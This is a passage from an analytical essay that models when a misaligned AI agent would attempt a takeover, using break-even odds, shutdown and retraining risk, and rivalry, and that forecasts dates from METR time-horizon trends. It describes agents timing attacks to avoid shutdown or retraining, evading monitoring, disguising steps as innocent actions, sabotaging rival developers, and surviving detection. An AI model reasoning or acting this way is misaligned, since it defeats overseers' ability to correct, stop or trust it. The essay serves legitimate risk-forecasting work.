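So an agent with a γ of 0.99 and a 1 percent chance of shutdown would comply unless its chance of success was above 51 percent, even though Saklakov describes it as having a strong incentive to take over. If trying meant giving up ten steps' worth of reward, the threshold would rise to 61 percent. But a more patient agent facing the same risk of shutdown would try at much lower odds, because it cares more about the distant rewards it would lose if it were shut down.

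In the model, the agent also gets the same reward per step after a takeover as before. A misaligned agent might pursue its goals far more effectively once nobody could interfere. If its reward per step after a takeover were ten times as high, the 51 percent would fall to 5 percent.

Saklakov also argues that peace cannot last if the agent has anything to gain from a takeover, since people who understood this would shut it down first. That assumes people know the agent's goals. If they only suspected a problem and shut down all agents more often, they could make agents more willing to attempt a takeover. Raising the chance of shutdown from 1 to 10 percent per step lowers the break-even odds of an agent with a γ of 0.99 from 51 to 9 percent. Shutting down only agents that misbehave would avoid this, because it makes failure worse for the agent without making compliance worse.

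Finally, the costs and risks in the model never change, so the agent should act either immediately or never. Saklakov acknowledges that the analysis would be more complex if an agent's chances could improve with time.

### When waiting improves the odds

Suppose an agent has a 10 percent chance of success now and would have a 30 percent chance later. Waiting gives it better odds if its chance of still being in place by then is more than one in three. If that chance is 25 percent, waiting gives it a 7.5 percent chance of success overall, so it does better to try now. If it is 50 percent, waiting gives it a 15 percent chance, so it does better to wait.

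This calculation assumes that losing its place is no better for the agent than failing. But an agent that people retire after years of honest work might still have got something it wanted. If retirement is worth 10 on the earlier scale and success is worth 100, the agent with a 25 percent chance of staying gets an expected value of 15 by waiting and 10 by trying now, so it would wait after all.

Waiting can also be a gradual choice. On METR's average success curve, the odds of completing a given task grow by a factor of about 1.8 each time T50 doubles. If T50 doubles every D months, the chance of success p grows at a relative rate of (0.6/D)(1 − p) per month. An agent that wants the best overall chance should wait as long as this rate is higher than h, the rate at which it risks losing its place. It should therefore act when

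p = 1 − hD/0.6

This gives the following odds at which an agent would act:

| Risk of losing its place per month | T50 doubles every 3.6 months | T50 doubles every 207 days |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 88% | 77% |
| 5% | 69% | 42% |
| 10% | 37% | at once |

Faster progress gives the agent more reason to wait, because each month improves its odds by more. If progress is slow and agents are replaced often, it has no reason to wait. These figures assume that the task stays equally hard. If people were improving their security at the same time, waiting would help the agent less.

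More importantly, METR's doubling time compares successive models. A single model's T50 does not double every few months while it waits. The agent can still learn about its surroundings, gain access to more systems and earn people's trust, but most of the improvement in the table would be in its successors. A misaligned agent would benefit from that improvement only if its successors shared its goals.

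Further training could replace a misaligned agent's unintended goal with another, which would make little difference to people but would be a disaster for an agent that cared only about the first. One theory is that an agent can protect its goal by performing well in training, because nothing in its behaviour would then lead training to change the goal. But nothing would make training preserve the goal either, so it could still change by accident. An agent might try to steer its own training, but that seems very difficult. The company could also replace the model with a better one.

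So the first agent to attempt a takeover might be a flawed one that acted early because it expected retraining to change its goals. It would have to understand why taking power was useful and be confident enough to try, but it might still be worse than people at many tasks. This conclusion depends on how much the agent minds its goals being changed. If retraining changes them only slightly, its successor may still do most of what it wants. An agent without fixed long-term goals might not mind at all, so the prospect of retraining would give it no reason to act early.

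### Rivals

Other AIs give a misaligned agent another reason to hurry. If several agents want incompatible things and only one can end up in control, each has to overcome its rivals as well as people. In a simple model, an agent's chance of taking control is its chance of defeating humanity divided by the number of equally strong competitors.

Suppose an agent starts with a 1 percent chance of defeating humanity, and each year this chance doubles while the number of competitors grows by half. The agent does best to wait about six and a half years, until it is certain to defeat humanity, but with about 15 contenders by then, its overall chance is 7 percent. If instead its chance grows by half each year and the number of competitors doubles, its overall chance falls from the first day, so it should attack immediately, at 1 percent. It should also attack immediately if it starts at 0.01 percent,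 because only the growth rates matter. Agents that improve slowly are therefore the most likely to attack early and fail.

Rivalry also favours quick but unreliable plans. In the first case, a plan that was ready after three years but had only a 50 percent chance of defeating humanity would give the agent a 15 percent chance overall, more than twice what it would get from the perfect plan.

The model assumes that the agents cannot cooperate. Two AIs with different goals might agree on a compromise reflecting their relative power, or pool their knowledge and attack together. Such agreements would be hard to keep if each AI expected to gain by betraying the other first, and an agent could report a rival to people to win their trust. But AIs may be able to prove their intentions to each other in ways that humans cannot. An agent could also try to delay its rivals, for example by sabotaging their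 developers. The number of serious rivals might stay small if training a leading model remained very expensive.

### Would the first attempts fail?

One reason to expect early failures is that intelligence in one field does not guarantee good judgement in others. Isaac Newton spent much of his time on alchemy, and the chess champion Bobby Fischer believed in conspiracy theories that did not harm his chess. Developers find and correct faults that affect a model's ordinary work, but they have less reason to correct those that would show only if it tried to take over the world.

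The second premise is that a takeover requires almost faultless work in fields where the agent has had no practice. It cannot train on past examples of secret worldwide conspiracies run by an AI. It also could not calculate some things in advance, such as how thousands of people would react or whether a new weapon would work. It would have to experiment, and the experiments could expose it.

If both premises are true, an AI could be capable of escaping and starting an attack long before it could win. Such agents cannot all wait until they can win, because they may be replaced or face stronger rivals. Some will try too soon, so failed attempts should come before a successful one.

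This argument is stronger when many agents judge their chances independently, because the first to act are those that most overrate their odds. Suppose every agent needs ten years to prepare, but their estimates vary around that figure with a standard deviation of two years. On average, the first attack then comes after about eight years if there are three agents, seven years if there are ten, and three and a half years if there are 1,000.

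Overconfidence can make a catastrophe more or less likely. Imagine 100 agents that each have a 5 percent chance of success and would try if they thought their chance was above 10 percent. If their estimates are typically wrong by a factor of two in either direction, about 16 of them will try. The first will almost certainly fail. If that failure leads people to stop the others, the total risk is 5 percent. If it doesn't, and the attempts are independent, there is a 56 percent chance that at least one of the 16 succeeds.

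However, copies of one model would tend to misjudge their odds in the same way. The number of independent judgements may therefore be closer to the number of different models in use, and with only a few of those, an extreme misjudgement is much less likely.

An agent may also know where it is weak. If it has never done something before, it can choose a plan that doesn't require it, or find an innocent reason to practise. So far, models seem poor at this kind of judgement. METR found this when it tested whether they could tell which ways of evading monitoring would work. But an agent that knew its judgement was poor might wait longer before trying.

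The premise that models aren't trained in takeover skills is also becoming less convincing. Companies deliberately train models in planning, persuasion and cybersecurity because these skills are useful. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were being tested on one of these skills.

Even if early agents are too weak to succeed, stronger ones may soon follow. Computer programs went from beating good Go players to beating the best in months. But self-driving cars have taken far longer than people expected, partly because unusual events on the road are hard to practise. A takeover seems more like driving, since the agent cannot prepare by playing millions of games against itself, as a Go program can.

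As a rough estimate from METR's average curve, T50 would have to double 3.7 times to raise an agent's chance of success at an attempt of fixed difficulty from 10 to 50 percent, and another 3.7 times to raise it to 90 percent. At one doubling every 3.6 months, each stage would last about 13 months. If the first agents to consider an attempt had break-even odds of 40 percent, T50 would have to double only about once to raise the chance of success from there to 50 percent.

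### Skill at takeover, deception and self-assessment

Whether people get a warning depends partly on the order in which models acquire particular skills, not only on their overall intelligence. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, interpreting an argument by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, separates three such skills: taking over, deceiving people, and judging one's own chances of success. An agent can be strong in one and weak in another.

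If agents learn to deceive people and judge their own chances before they are good at taking over, they may stay hidden until they are likely to win. If they learn to deceive but still misjudge their chances, some will attack too early and fail. If they are poor at deception, people may discover their intentions before they try anything. That would also be a useful warning, although people might dismiss a suspicious plan more easily than an actual attack.

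An agent that judges its chances accurately may still act when they are low. For example, an agent with break-even odds of 10 percent might correctly judge that it had a 15 percent chance of success, and try because it expected to lose its position soon. People would then see a failed attempt about as often as they would from an agent that wrongly expected to succeed. So for early failures to be rare, agents must also have a good reason to wait.

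Evidence from 2026 suggests that models became good at breaking into computer systems before they became good at hiding what they did or judging whether they would succeed. If that order continues, early attempts should be clumsy. But companies have reasons to train all three skills, even if they never intend to train deception. For example, a model that predicts its own success well is more useful because it can ask for help when it is likely to fail.

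### Would people recognise a warning shot?

A failed attempt warns people only if they notice it and understand what the agent was trying to do. Suppose each attempt has a 10 percent chance of taking over, people notice half of the failures, and they recognise a third of those as takeover attempts. Each attempt then has a 15 percent chance of producing a recognised warning, against a 10 percent chance of success. If attempts continued until one either succeeded or produced a recognised warning, there would be a 40 percent chance that the takeover came first.

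Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a failed attempt is unlikely to be a clear warning. People could attribute it to a software fault, careless work by one company or an AI that was only trying to pass a test. The company might also keep the incident secret. Those who stood to lose from a pause in AI development would have a strong reason to accept the least alarming explanation.

Ambiguous evidence should change people's minds only a little. If someone thinks there is a 5 percent chance that an incident was a bid for power, evidence that is twice as likely if it was a bid for power than if it was ordinary cheating should raise the figure to about 10 percent. Evidence that is a hundred times as likely should raise it to 84 percent. An attempt usually has to get quite far before it produces evidence that strong, and by then it is also more likely to succeed.

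On the other hand, people sometimes react strongly to a disaster even when its cause says little about future risk. The accident at Chernobyl slowed the growth of nuclear power in many countries. If an AI killed several hundred people, the public might demand strict limits without waiting to learn whether the deaths were intended. A series of increasingly serious attacks would be harder to dismiss than a single one, though a few laughable early failures might persuade people that there was nothing to fear.

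An agent that is good at predicting people's reactions could choose a plan in which each step had an innocent explanation, such as backing up files or needing wider access to finish a task. If people caught it partway, they might treat the incident as a mistake. Such a plan might be slower or less likely to succeed, but the agent would lose less if it failed, so it would be willing to try at lower odds of success.

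## How reliability and recovery assumptions move forecast dates

Many forecasts of dangerous AI start from a task length, such as a month of human work, and estimate when the best models' time horizon will reach it. The date depends on the chance of success the forecaster requires. Even if two agents improved at the same speed, one willing to act at 10 percent odds of success would be ready years before one that would act only at 99 percent.

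### The delay formula

Suppose T50 doubles every D months and the success curve keeps its shape, so that T99 and every other time horizon stays a fixed fraction of T50. Each of them then also doubles every D months, but reaches a given task length later than T50 does. If T_R is the time horizon at success rate R, the delay is

delay = D × log₂(T50/T_R)

The logarithm is the number of times T_R must double to reach the current T50. On the exponential curve, T99 is about 1/69 of T50, so it must double 6.1 times.

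Ord estimated these delays in 2025, when METR put the doubling time at seven months. He gave about one year for T80, two for T90, four for T99 and six for T99.9. The table shows the unrounded results for his curve, and what they become if T50 doubles every four months:

| Required success | Doublings needed | Delay at 7 months | Delay at 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.6 | 11 months | 7 months |
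| 90% | 2.7 | 19 months | 11 months |
| 99% | 6.1 | 43 months | 24 months |
| 99.9% | 9.4 | 66 months | 38 months |

With faster progress, the four-year delay for a 99 percent success rate shrinks to two years, and the six-year delay for 99.9 percent shrinks to about three. The number of doublings depends only on the curve and the required success rate, so reducing the time each doubling takes shortens every delay in the same proportion.

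A doubling time of four months is close to recent estimates. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026), a study of whether companies will use AI to build software they now buy, finds that T50 has doubled about every 129 days since 2023. Jonas Moss's reanalysis of METR's data gives 4.3 months.

If researchers have measured both time horizons, they can use the formula without assuming a curve. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's T80 was a quarter of its T50, a difference of two doublings, so Ord also gave a delay of 14 months for 80 percent success. *BRIDGE* (2026), which estimates human working times from the models' own results, puts T80 at about 40 minutes and T50 at about two hours. That ratio, one third, is almost exactly what the exponential curve predicts. METR's ratio for Claude Opus 4.6 is one tenth. If time horizons double every four months, the delay for 80 percent success would be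 about six months with a ratio of one third and about 13 months with a ratio of one tenth.

Repeated runs of the same task give another measure of the delay. Zhao cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría of how often models succeed four times in a row. Models have an even chance of doing so on tasks about 2.4 times shorter than T50, which amounts to a delay of five months if task length doubles every four months. For four different tasks in a row, METR's average curve gives a delay of 11 months. The delay is shorter for repeated runs because they tend to end the same way. An attempt to cause a catastrophe would consist mostly of different tasks, so the longer delay is the better guide.

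### A worked example

The following dates are an illustration, not a forecast. Suppose an attempt would take a person a month of work (167 hours). Claude Opus 4.6 had a T50 of 12 hours in early February 2026, and T50 doubles every four months. It must double 3.8 times to reach 167 hours, which takes about 15 months. In May 2027, the best models would therefore have an even chance of completing the attempt.

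Requiring a 99 percent chance adds 24 months on the exponential curve, 31 on the log-logistic with a slope of 0.6, and 41 on the Weibull with k = 0.6. With other doubling times, the dates are:

| T50 doubles every | 50% | 99%, exponential | 99%, log-logistic | 99%, Weibull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | Jan 2027 | Jul 2028 | Nov 2028 | Jul 2029 |
| 4 months | May 2027 | May 2029 | Nov 2029 | Oct 2030 |
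| 7 months | Apr 2028 | Nov 2031 | Oct 2032 | Mar 2034 |

The choice of curve affects the forecast date less when progress is faster. At the shortest doubling time, which is METR's January 2026 estimate for models released since 2024, the three curves give 99 percent dates within 12 months of each other. The dates are more than two years apart if each doubling takes seven months.

Fits to Opus 4.6's own results give later dates than the exponential curve. METR's log-logistic fit implies a T99 of about 19 seconds, which would have to double 15 times to reach 167 hours. At four months per doubling, that takes until January 2031. The version of the fit that gives every model the same slope implies a T99 of about two minutes, which moves the date to March 2030.

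If a 10 percent chance is enough, the exponential curve gives October 2026, seven months before the 50 percent date. The other two curves fall more slowly beyond T50, so they give earlier dates. The Weibull gives May 2026 and the log-logistic gives late February 2026. The curves with the latest 99 percent dates also have the earliest 10 percent dates.

The example shows how long the period could be between the first attempts that have some chance of success and the first that are almost certain to succeed. If agents have break-even odds of 10 percent, that period lasts 31 months on the exponential curve and about four years on the others. The example does not show that models released in early 2026 had a one in ten chance of causing a catastrophe. METR's tasks are self-contained and mostly forgive mistakes, and METR calls its measurements above 16 hours unreliable. It also warns against speculating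 about month-long time horizons, because most month-long projects, unlike its tasks, involve working with other people.

### How much recovery can change the date

If an agent can recover from nine in ten of the failures that would otherwise end its attempt, its hazard rate falls to a tenth of what it was. On the exponential curve, this makes every time horizon ten times as long, equivalent to 3.3 doublings. The 99 percent date then moves 13 months earlier, from May 2029 to April 2028.

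More generally, if the agent survives a share r of these failures, the date moves forward by

D × log₂(1/(1 − r)) / k

where k is the Weibull shape, or 1 for the exponential curve. Surviving half of the failures saves one doubling on the exponential curve, or four months. Surviving 99 in 100 saves 27 months, which is more than the entire delay for requiring 99 percent success. With k = 0.6, surviving nine in ten saves 22 months, because the Weibull curve needs more doublings for the same reduction in failures.

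These must be failures that remain after the agent's own repairs, because T50 already includes those repairs. The share has to come from something METR's tests do not allow, such as trying again after a silent failure or continuing after people have noticed.

Monitoring therefore limits how much time the agent can gain by recovering from failures. If people notice one failure in five and always stop the attempt when they do, r cannot exceed 80 percent, and the agent gains at most nine months on the exponential curve. If they notice half of the failures, it gains at most four months. The gain could be much larger at a company that notices failures but does not act on them, as was the case at OpenAI for part of the summer of 2026.

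None of this helps an agent whose plan contains a step it can never complete. In that case, the date depends on when a better model arrives or the agent finds another plan.

### Which assumption matters most

The baseline forecast for the next table is May 2029. It assumes a 99 percent chance of success, the exponential curve, and no recovery beyond what METR's tests include. Each row changes only one assumption.

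| Assumption | Starting value | Changed to | Effect on the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling time | 4 months | 89 days | 11 months earlier |
| | | 7 months | 30 months later |
| Required success | 99% | 50% | 24 months earlier |
| | | 10% | 31 months earlier |
| Length of the attempt | 167 hours | 40 hours | 8 months earlier |
| | | 2,000 hours | 14 months later |
| Curve | Exponential | Log-logistic | 6 months later |
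| | | Weibull | 16 months later |
| T50 in February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 hours | 5 months later |
| | | 66 hours | 10 months earlier |
| Failures survived | None | Half | 4 months earlier |
| | | Nine in ten | 13 months earlier |

Changing the doubling time moves the forecast date most, with 40 months between the earliest and latest dates. Changing the required success rate moves it by 31 months, though including a 99.9 percent requirement would add 13 months and make this the largest effect. The choice of curve and the share of failures survived matter about half as much or less.

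The T50 values are the ends of the confidence interval that Lee reports for Opus 4.6. The interval runs from 5 to 66 hours, which is fewer than four doublings. An error in the starting point shifts the forecast date only once, whereas each remaining doubling adds to the shift if the doubling time is wrong.

Forecasters can reduce their uncertainty about the doubling time by measuring more models, but the required success rate depends on what the forecast is for. A forecast of when a misaligned agent might first try to cause a catastrophe should use the agent's break-even odds. A forecast of when people could no longer count on an attempt failing needs a higher rate, perhaps 50 or 90 percent. A 99 percent requirement suits only an agent that will not act until it is nearly certain of success, so using it to forecast when the danger begins would give a date that is too late.

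Forecasters also have to guess how long the attempt would take. One reassuring argument is based on the assumption that a catastrophe would require at least a working year, or 2,000 hours. When the best models had a T50 of two hours, they were short of that by a factor of 1,000, or about ten doublings. But people can divide much of a year's work into independent parts that an AI can do in parallel, so the relevant length is that of the longest part that cannot be divided. Critics of the argument doubt that a catastrophe needs any single part that takes a year, and some think that agents able to do a month's work reliably would be no more limited by task length than people are. A shorter indivisible part brings the forecast date forward, but the agent must still complete all the other parts, and each gives people another chance to notice.

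### Growth that is not exponential

All these dates assume that every doubling takes equally long. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, gives significant weight to a faster pattern. *Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders* models it by making each doubling take 10 percent less time than the one before. One reason to expect this speedup is that going from one-month to two-month tasks may require less progress than going from one-hour to two-hour tasks, because skill at long-term planning carries over to longer tasks.

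If the first doubling in the worked example takes four months and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the one before, the 50 percent date moves from May 2027 to March 2027. The 99 percent date moves from May 2029 to April 2028 on the exponential curve. On the Weibull curve, requiring 99 percent instead of 50 percent delays the date by 18 months rather than 41. Higher success rates take more doublings to reach, so their dates move more when each doubling is quicker than the last. Taken literally, this pattern fits an infinite number of doublings into 40 months, so the time horizon at every success rate below 100 percent would become infinite by June 2029.

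If each doubling instead took 10 percent longer than the last, the 50 percent date would be July 2027 and the 99 percent date April 2031. The delay between the two dates would grow to 45 months.

METR's data cannot settle which pattern is right. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss fitted several growth curves that matched past results about equally well. For tasks that take a person a month, they give these average dates:

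| Growth of the time horizon | 50% success | 80% success | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | Sep 2028 | Oct 2030 | 25 months |
| Faster, power law | Jan 2028 | Jun 2029 | 17 months |
| Faster, quadratic | Nov 2027 | Jan 2029 | 14 months |

The 80 percent column uses Moss's marginal horizon, which is for randomly chosen tasks. For tasks of typical difficulty, the gap is only three to five months. Errors in the recorded human times probably make the marginal gap too wide, but the comparison between growth curves does not depend on its exact size. Thomas Kwa of METR guessed that exponential growth or something slightly faster would fit best if Moss included models back to 2019.

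Agents' ability to recover from mistakes is one of the main reasons to expect faster growth in the length of tasks they can complete. According to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, an agent that keeps noticing and repairing its mistakes could eventually work on a task of any length. Each doubling of task length would be easier than the last. Redwood Research thinks this is already happening at the 50 percent level for software tasks whose results are easy to check. On many other tasks, agents still make mistakes they have trouble recognising.

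A forecaster who assumes faster growth for this reason risks counting recovery twice by also moving the date earlier for it. The growth rate already includes agents' ability to repair their own work. Only the ability to survive being noticed, or to try again after a failed run, could justify a further adjustment.

### If reliability lags behind

T99 might also grow more slowly than T50. If T50 doubled every four months and T99 every six, T99 would start at about ten minutes on the exponential curve and reach 167 hours in January 2031. That is 20 months later than if both doubled every four months, and the gap between the 50 and 99 percent dates would be wider for longer tasks.

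METR's measurements show little sign of a lag at 80 percent reliability, as T80 has grown about as fast as T50. *BRIDGE* also found similar growth rates, with T80 doubling about every six to seven months. Neither result rules out a lag at 99 percent.

Results from real work point to slower progress. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares data on OpenAI's internal use of AI with forecasts based on METR's chart. Between June and October 2026, the length of the internal tasks that AI could complete with 80 percent success grew much more slowly than those forecasts implied. The article argues that tests with automatic scoring favour tidy tasks and so overstate what AI can do in practice.

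This comparison is between real work and a benchmark at the same success rate, so it does not show that reliability lags behind T50. Reliability would be lagging only if AI's 50 percent horizon in OpenAI's work had grown faster than its 80 percent horizon. The data also cover only four months at one company. But an attempt to cause a catastrophe would resemble messy real work more than a self-contained test. If the slower growth continued, both the 50 and the 99 percent dates in the worked example would be too early.

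### What published forecasts assume

On METR's long-run trend, the task length that agents can handle doubles every six to seven months and reaches a month of human work in 2030. That date assumes a 50 percent success rate, which counts runs where the agent repairs its own mistakes as successes, but it allows no second run and assumes nobody is watching for suspicious behaviour. The worked example gives April 2028 for the same task at seven months per doubling. Its date is earlier because it starts from Opus 4.6, which was well above the previous trend.

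A forecast posted on an online forum in February 2026 gives January 2029 as the date when an AI agent would have even odds of completing a month-long plan. It starts from a T50 of five hours and assumes a doubling time of seven months. Changing only the worked example's starting T50 to five hours moves its date from May to October 2027. Changing its doubling time to seven months as well moves the date another 15 months, to January 2029.

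The same forecast uses a Weibull curve with k = 0.7 for success rates other than 50 percent. A month-long plan reaches a 10 percent chance of success around July 2027 and 25 percent around March 2028. If k were 0.37, the value for METR's human testers, the 10 percent date would move to April 2026. The 50 percent date of January 2029 would not change, since every curve passes through T50. The forecast assumes that k results from how current models are built and so would not improve if they were made larger. In its scenario where investment in AI collapses, T50 doubles only every 24 months after reaching 20 hours, and the 50 percent date moves to about 2033.

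The forecast makes one generous assumption about recovery, in the case of an agent that tries to set up its own business, which is also a month-long plan. With a T50 of 40 hours, the agent has a 16 percent chance of success per try. The forecast raises this to 83 percent over ten tries, assuming that the tries are independent and that nobody stops the agent after a failure. If people stopped it after a quarter of its failures, its chance over ten tries would be only about 43 percent.

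Other forecasts estimate when AI could take over programmers' work, which might speed up AI research. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* explicitly estimates the time horizon and level of reliability a "superhuman coder" would need, and then when AI will reach both. But a coder's failures are mostly recoverable, because colleagues can send faulty work back. The date for a superhuman coder therefore can't be used as the date for an agent that has to stay unnoticed.

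The same forecasters later built a larger model, described in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). Its milestone is an automated coder, and Moss uses 125 years of human work as a possible threshold for it. Under exponential growth, his average date for that threshold is July 2032 at 50 percent success and August 2034 at 80 percent. Under quadratic growth, the dates are December 2029 and December 2030. Raising the required success rate therefore delays the milestone less than switching from quadratic to exponential growth does. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) similarly criticizes the AI Futures Model because one parameter, which controls how quickly doublings get easier, can move the date of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

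The 99 percent in the title of METR's note is the share of AI research that AI would do, not its chance of success at any one task. Older models such as Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and Epoch AI's GATE also measure automation this way. They divide research into many tasks and estimate the computing needed to go from automating 20 percent of them to automating all of them. In such models, reliability affects the forecast only through the decision to count a task as automated. An AI that failed at one task in ten might still count as automating the work if people could easily check it, but the same failure rate could ruin a covert attempt to cause a catastrophe.

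Late in 2026, several forecasters moved their dates earlier after a new METR report. *Quickly, There's No Time* describes a prediction by Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, that progress will be very rapid and that an AI takeover could happen within six to 12 months. In the worked example, that period runs roughly from the 50 percent date to six months after it. An agent's chance of success during that period would be at most about 78 percent on the exponential curve. Such an early takeover would therefore require an agent that accepted a substantial risk of failure, an attempt much shorter than a month of human work, or progress much faster than one doubling every four months. Christiano expects progress to be that fast.
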